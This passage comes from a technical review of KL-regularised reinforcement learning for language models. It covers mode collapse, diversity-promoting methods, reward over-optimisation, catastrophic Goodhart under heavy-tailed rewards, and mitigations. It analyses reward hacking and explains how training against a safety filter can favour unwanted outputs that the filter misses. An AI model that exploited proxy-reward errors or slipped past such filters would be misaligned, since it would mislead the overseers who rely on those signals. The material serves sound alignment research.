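| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 / 1,796 | 4,114 / 3,654 | 7 / 6 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 / 5,635 | 1,427 / 1,407 | 35 / 36 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 / 1,235 | 4,360 / 3,943 | 8 / 8 |

Average yield rose by 4% to 12% with MARA, though in several cases the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The number of distant groups did not improve, so MARA found more good molecules without clearly finding more kinds of them. GX-Chen and colleagues summarize MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality, but that fits these results only for some kinds of diversity.

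This is partly due to how a mode is defined. MARA gives every output above the threshold the same probability, so ten rewordings of one idea together get ten times the probability of an idea with a single wording, and differences in reward above the threshold have no effect. With the original graded rewards and τ = 1, D would be no more common than B, although D's reward is twice as high. For long texts, the bonus can exceed the reward. A response 50 nats less probable than the anchor gets 5 extra points at β = 0.1, so the threshold has to exclude strange outputs reliably.

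### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute collapse to the way ordinary training weights each outcome by its current probability. For exact plain-gradient training on the average reward, they show that

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its reward minus the current average. The equation expresses the plain gradient's bias towards answers that are already common.

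They conclude that collapse is inevitable under any regularisation or optimisation algorithm, but the equation doesn't support so broad a claim. A KL penalty adds a term that balances the others at π*, and the natural gradient leaves the odds between equally rewarded outcomes unchanged even without a penalty. The equation describes one path of optimisation, so it is a good explanation of collapse in the training part of the accounting identity.

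Their remedy divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, treating that probability as a fixed number in the update. The average update is then Σ r(o) ∇ln p(o), which is the gradient for minimising the forward KL divergence from a distribution proportional to the reward. For the four responses, that distribution assigns a probability of 0 to A, 0.25 each to B and C, and 0.5 to D. The reference model doesn't affect this distribution unless the developers add a KL penalty. The distribution also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 5 to every reward would change the probabilities to 0.21, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.29, but would not change the KL-penalised target.

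The researchers estimate each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions that appeared in the model's samples. That share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with their method for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules.

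These large gains depend on a definition of "the same outcome". If every response in a group counts as different, they all have the same estimated frequency, and the scaling only multiplies the rewards by a constant. With groups of four, coverage on the causal puzzles was 18%, barely above GRPO's. Sinha and colleagues also report that the policy still collapses onto a few ways of reaching each outcome.

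Their molecule results are harder to interpret. On ALL-AMIDE, the method found 1,478 molecules above the 0.80 threshold, while REINVENT found one. But REINVENT did far worse here than in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, where it found 100 such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The size of the improvement may therefore depend heavily on the setup.

### Matching a distribution of rewards

FlowRL (Zhu et al., 2025) learns an estimate of the partition function and trains the policy towards a Boltzmann distribution over rewards. It covered fewer solutions than GRPO in two of HypoSpace's three domains and only slightly more in the third, so training towards a spread-out distribution does not guarantee that the policy reaches it.

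*Beyond Mode Collapse* combines GRPO with an approximation to forward KL matching. For each group of responses, the method computes a Boltzmann distribution over their rewards and penalises the squared difference between this distribution and the policy's relative preferences within the group. The group contains only responses that the policy has just sampled, so the method cannot restore a solution that has stopped appearing.

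This calculation measures the policy's preferences by average log-probability per token, to avoid favouring short responses. This makes the implied target much sharper than it looks. At a temperature of 1, if two 400-token responses differ in reward by 0.1, their average log-probabilities must also differ by 0.1. Their total log-probabilities then differ by 40 nats, which is a probability ratio of about 10¹⁷.

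The main results measure the quality of solutions, not their variety. On ten visual optimisation tasks, such as finding short routes, the method reached 43.1% of the quality of a reference solver, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. It did worse than FlowRL on the covering tasks (22.1% against 26.2%). Its policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's during training, so the gains may come from better search rather than a wider range of final answers.

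### Rewarding variety directly

A reward that scores each response separately doesn't measure whether a group of responses is repetitive. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore rewards responses for differing from one another. The model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, such as "role 3", and each answer gets a bonus based on how much its meaning differs from the most similar of the other five. Only answers above a quality threshold for that prompt get the bonus, which discourages the model from giving irrelevant answers just to be different.

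When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the original Qwen3-8B produced 18 different shades and the trained model produced 40. On open-ended tasks in science and creative writing, the trained model scored 0.482 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of DivPO, which applies DPO to responses that are both good and unusual. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose. The variety score is close to what the training rewarded, but a separate entropy-based measure also improved.

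The bonus depends on the other responses, so the reward is no longer a fixed function of one output, and the Boltzmann formula does not give the optimum. The variety also comes from changing the role number between samples. Without a role number, the model is meant to keep its standard behaviour, so someone who sends the same plain prompt many times should not expect the same gain.

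## What happens when the reward is wrong?

A reward is usually a proxy for something harder to measure, such as how useful a response really is. Write it as r(y) = u(y) + e(y), where u is the true quality and e is the error. The target distribution then contains a separate factor for the error:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/β) exp(e(y)/β) / Z

An error of e in a response's reward multiplies its odds against any correctly scored response by exp(e/β). An error of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. An error shared by every response to a prompt cancels, so only differences in error change the distribution. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image models, gives the simplest case. If the reference model produces two outputs equally often and the proxy ranks the worse one higher, the target distribution gives the worse one a higher probability.

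Reward errors can change the odds enormously yet do limited harm if they are all small. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, a policy's true improvement over the reference model is at least its improvement in reward minus 2ε. With errors of at most 0.1, the true improvement can fall short of the improvement in reward by no more than 0.2, whatever β is. Serious harm requires large errors, but a small β can concentrate the target distribution on them even if they are rare. An overrated output with reference probability q can receive more probability than all accurately scored outputs of the same quality combined once its error exceeds β ln(1/q). For a one-in-a-million output, that threshold is 13.8 at β = 1, but only 0.14 at β = 0.01.

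### When true quality starts to fall

As λ = 1/β increases, the log-probability of each response changes at the rate r(y) − E[r]. Weighting these rates by true quality gives

dE[u] / dλ = Σ π_λ(y) u(y) (r(y) − E[r]) = Cov(u, r)

Weakening the penalty improves true quality as long as quality and reward have a positive covariance under the current distribution. Over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls, begins when this covariance turns negative. The reward r is the true quality u plus an error e, so the covariance equals Var(u) + Cov(u, e). It is negative only if the error tends to be higher for worse responses, strongly enough that Cov(u, e) < −Var(u).

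Suppose D's reward of 2 is a mistake and D is really only as good as A. The true qualities of A, B, C and D are then 0, 1, 1 and 0.

| β | KL from reference (nats) | Expected reward | True quality | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 0.87 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.51 | −0.17 |
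| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.85 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 2.00 | 0.0004 | −0.0004 |

Among the reference model's responses, this reward has a correlation of 0.69 with true quality, so it would look useful in a test on ordinary samples. It is useful down to β ≈ 0.87. Below that, D becomes common enough to make the correlation negative.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the zero-covariance condition for a sampler that approximates the target, and use it to choose the temperature. They also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too general. Suppose the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true quality is 1 for scores from 0.5 to 0.9, 5 for scores above 0.999 and 0 otherwise. As β decreases, average quality rises from 0.41 to 0.56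 at β = 1/3, falls to 0.20 at β = 1/30 and then climbs towards 5. For the exponential target, the theorem's conclusion does hold if average quality at a given proxy score rises and then falls as the score increases, which is the pattern that usually worries developers.

### The square-root relation

The relation given earlier for normally distributed rewards, a gain of σ√(2 KL), follows from the partition function. If the reference model's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

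ln Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²)

If the reward r is normally distributed under the reference model, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, differentiating ln Z with respect to 1/β gives the target's expected reward, E[r] = μ + σ²/β. The target's KL divergence from the reference model is E[r]/β − ln Z, which equals σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β shows that the divergence equals the square of the gain in expected reward over μ, divided by 2σ². With σ = 1, a gain of 2 requires a divergence of 2 nats, and a gain of 4 requires 8.

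No other policy, however it is trained, can gain more for the same divergence. The objective never exceeds β ln Z, so any policy's gain is at most β KL + σ²/(2β). This bound is lowest at β = σ/√(2 KL), where it equals σ√(2 KL). In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

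Yuntao Bai and colleagues reported the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They suggested that training makes only small changes to the policy. For a small change, the reward grows in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square, so the reward gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The target distribution behaves this way near the reference model even if the rewards are not normally distributed. In the four-response example at β = 2, the formula predicts a gain of 0.18 and the actual gain is 0.19. The change at each token can be small even when the total KL divergence looks large, since 10 nats over 200 tokens is an average of 0.05 nats per token.

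The formula also holds partway through training if training follows the ideal natural-gradient path, because every policy on that path is a Boltzmann distribution. Real training leaves this path, and some of its divergence comes from changes that do not affect the reward, which lowers the slope. So the theory explains the shape of the pattern and gives an upper bound, but it does not predict the slope of a particular run. Bai's group had guessed that the line might be an upper bound, and Mroueh proved a version of this.

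### Over-optimisation curves

If quality and reward are jointly normal with positive covariance, that covariance is the same at every β, so average quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. If the reward is quality u plus an independent error e, a share Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(e)) of the gain in reward is a gain in quality. When the two variances are equal, that share is half.

Experiments do show a decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses, and then optimised language models against the proxies. This let them measure "true" quality cheaply at every stage. With d = √KL, and with constants a and b that depend on the proxy and the method, quality followed

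best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the other at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so quality declined later. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

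Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against comparing different methods by their KL divergence. They attribute the first constant partly to noise in the proxy, and the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

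Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, quality still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping. This agrees with the ideal path, on which stopping early and raising β lead to the same policies. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall in quality than for the exact formula.

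Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, responses have independent normal qualities, and the possible gain is at most

σ √(2 min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of roughly ln(pM), the data cannot support further improvement. The researchers tested this with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so that test hardly separates the two logarithmic laws, although the larger proxies favoured the square root. In either case, data help slowly. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise √ln M by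 only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues got similar results with best-of-n and with exponentially reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Reweighting comes close to measuring over-optimisation in the target distribution, without the complications of training.

### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

All of this assumes that Z is finite. Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), so very high rewards must become rare faster than exp(r/β) grows. If rewards under the reference model have an exponential distribution with mean s, Z is finite only for β above s. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the upper tail of their distribution eventually exceeds every decaying exponential, Z is infinite at every β. The penalised objective then has no upper limit, and no optimal policy exists.

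Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how badly the penalty can fail in this case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To construct one, they take the outputs with a reward above a large threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t, for a fixed c. This adds about c or more to the expected reward, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

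For example, suppose that rewards are at least 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds more than 10 to the expected reward, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds more than 10, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with σ = 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of 50 nats.

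If the extreme rewards are errors, such a policy earns a huge reward while behaving almost exactly like the reference model, so its true quality hardly changes. Capping the KL divergence instead of penalising it doesn't help, because these policies can stay under any cap. The theorem requires no assumption about how errors relate to quality, but it proves only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. In the example, training would have to find outputs with a probability of one in a billion.

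Kwa and colleagues also state a reassuring result for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality: as β shrinks, true quality grows without limit if it has no upper bound. Their printed proof assumes the conclusion at its last step, but the result can be proved directly from the target formula. When quality u and error e are independent, exp((u + e)/β) splits into a factor for each, so quality has the same distribution under the target as it would with a perfect reward. The error increases the KL divergence but does not reduce quality. This argument needs Z to be finite at every β, which rules out exponential and heavier tails.

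Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a variance of 4. At β = 0.5, a perfect reward would raise average quality to 2, but this one raises it only to 0.49. As β shrinks further, quality approaches 1 and stays there, because the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with lucky errors. (The paper gives the limit as 0, for optimisation by a threshold on the reward, but among those outputs the better ones still need less luck, which makes the limit 1 there too.)

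### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The available evidence suggests that reward models usually don't produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution. A smaller reward model also gave roughly normal scores to random sequences of tokens, though Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then used a gradient-guided search for sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats, and would add less than 0.03 to the average reward.

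In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to create heavy tails artificially for one experiment.

A sample of 16,000 responses reveals little about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and a search for extreme scores can miss them. A cap on response length keeps Z finite, but a few rare, high-scoring outputs can still make up most of it. For example, if an output has probability exp(−50) under the reference model but the reward model scores it 100 points above everything else, then at β = 1 the target distribution produces almost nothing but that output.

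Ordinary over-optimisation can also happen when the reward errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that optimising Gao's proxies reduced true quality because the proxies' errors depended on quality. The covariance rule shows how this can happen even with four responses and bounded rewards.

### What the target keeps

A correct reward does not remove unwanted outputs completely either. Let S be a set of unwanted outputs, and let Δ be the largest gap between the highest reward and the reward of any output in S. The earlier lower bound for single responses, applied to S with Δ in place of the full range of rewards, gives

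π*(S) ≥ π_ref(S) exp(−Δ/β)

Suppose the reference model produces an unwanted output once in 10,000 responses, Δ = 5 and β = 1. The target then produces one with probability at least 0.0001 × exp(−5), or about 67 times in 100 million samples. The true figure may be higher, because the bound is close to exact only when nearly all other outputs earn the highest reward.

Halving β reduces the minimum to about 0.45 cases in 100 million. A small β suppresses outputs that the reward model correctly scores low, but also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives some unwanted outputs the highest score, Δ = 0 for those outputs, and they are at least as common under the target as under the reference model at any β.

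The bound describes the ideal target, and a trained model may produce fewer unwanted outputs or many more. The objective is nearly the same in either case. At β = 1, removing S from the target would lower the objective by less than one millionth of a point, and leaving S at its original rate of one in 10,000 would lower it by about 0.0004. Such outputs are also rare in training, so their rate depends largely on how the network generalises from other examples. Software that excludes improbable tokens during generation also changes the rate. The bound applies separately to each prompt, and a user trying to provoke bad behaviour will look for prompts on which π_ref(S) is much higher.

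### Larger penalties and better rewards

The most direct remedy is a larger β, which limits the damage from reward errors but also limits improvement and preserves more of the reference model's faults. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to the KL penalty and instead penalises large policy gradients, to steer training towards policies for which the proxy reward should remain accurate.

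Choosing β well requires some measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' method needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-n when n was about 50 or more. Developers could also apply the covariance rule during training by having people score a sample of the current policy's responses and checking whether those scores still rise with the reward. This finds the point where true quality is highest for the current reward, but improving on that point requires a better reward.

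Reward ensembles combine several reward models to reduce errors in the reward. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the typical error. If the error e falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the factor exp(e/β) at β = 0.1 falls from about 148 to 12. Averaging does not reduce errors that the models share, such as a preference for typical text. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Thomas Coste and colleagues and by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though Eisenstein's group concluded that ensembles do not eliminate it.

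Another approach is to make the reward pessimistic about unfamiliar responses. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary proxy but worsened those trained on the pessimistic reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) maximises a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference model. The bound depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with true quality, which developers have to estimate.

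New judgments help most on responses that the optimised policy will produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of true labels to repair the proxy before optimisation. Its method chooses responses to cover the distributions between the proxy's target and the true reward's target. Gao and colleagues consider retraining the proxy on fresh judgments over k rounds. If the constants in their curve stay the same and the distances across rounds add up to d, this raises final quality by b d ln k. Retraining reduces the decline from unfamiliar responses but not the loss from ordinary noise.

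### Bounded rewards and hard filters

A bounded reward guarantees a finite Z and limits how much any error can change the odds. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the score r with ln σ(r), where σ is the logistic function. Very good responses then get almost the same reward, while for very bad ones the reward still falls by about one point for each point r falls. Even if r is infinitely overestimated, the reward multiplies a response's odds relative to one with r = 0 by at most 2^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1. The paper also uses a smaller β with the transformed reward to reach the same KL divergence, which weakens this protection.

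Bounding the reward can introduce errors of its own. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose capped reward gives it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A bounded reward can also score wrong answers as correct. Suppose an automatic checker accepts all correct answers, which make up 30% of the reference model's output, and some wrong answers, which make up another 1%. However small β becomes, about 3% of the target's accepted answers are wrong.

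Changing the penalty is another way to control extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. They prove that, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, any fixed limit on this divergence keeps the expected reward finite. This limits how far the proxy's score can inflate, but does not guarantee that true quality improves. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares a KL penalty with the related chi-squared penalty. For language models, it uses K3 as the KL term in the loss. If the code differentiates that term as written, the chi-squared penalty is being compared with the forward KL divergence, not the penalty that leads to π*.

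A hard filter avoids the lower bound on unwanted outputs by giving them a factor of exactly zero:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) b(y), where b(y) is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for others

Applying the filter by discarding and resampling, as described earlier, takes almost no extra computation when unacceptable responses are rare.

The guarantee covers only the unwanted outputs that the filter detects. If the filter misses 1% of them in the earlier example, the count falls from at least 67 in 100 million to about 0.67, provided that the model's unwanted outputs are no harder to detect than those used to test the filter. Training against the filter can break this condition, because unwanted outputs that pass it keep their reward while those it catches lose theirs. A filter that only checks for a high proxy score is even weaker. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of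 quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average quality of the outputs that pass returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises.
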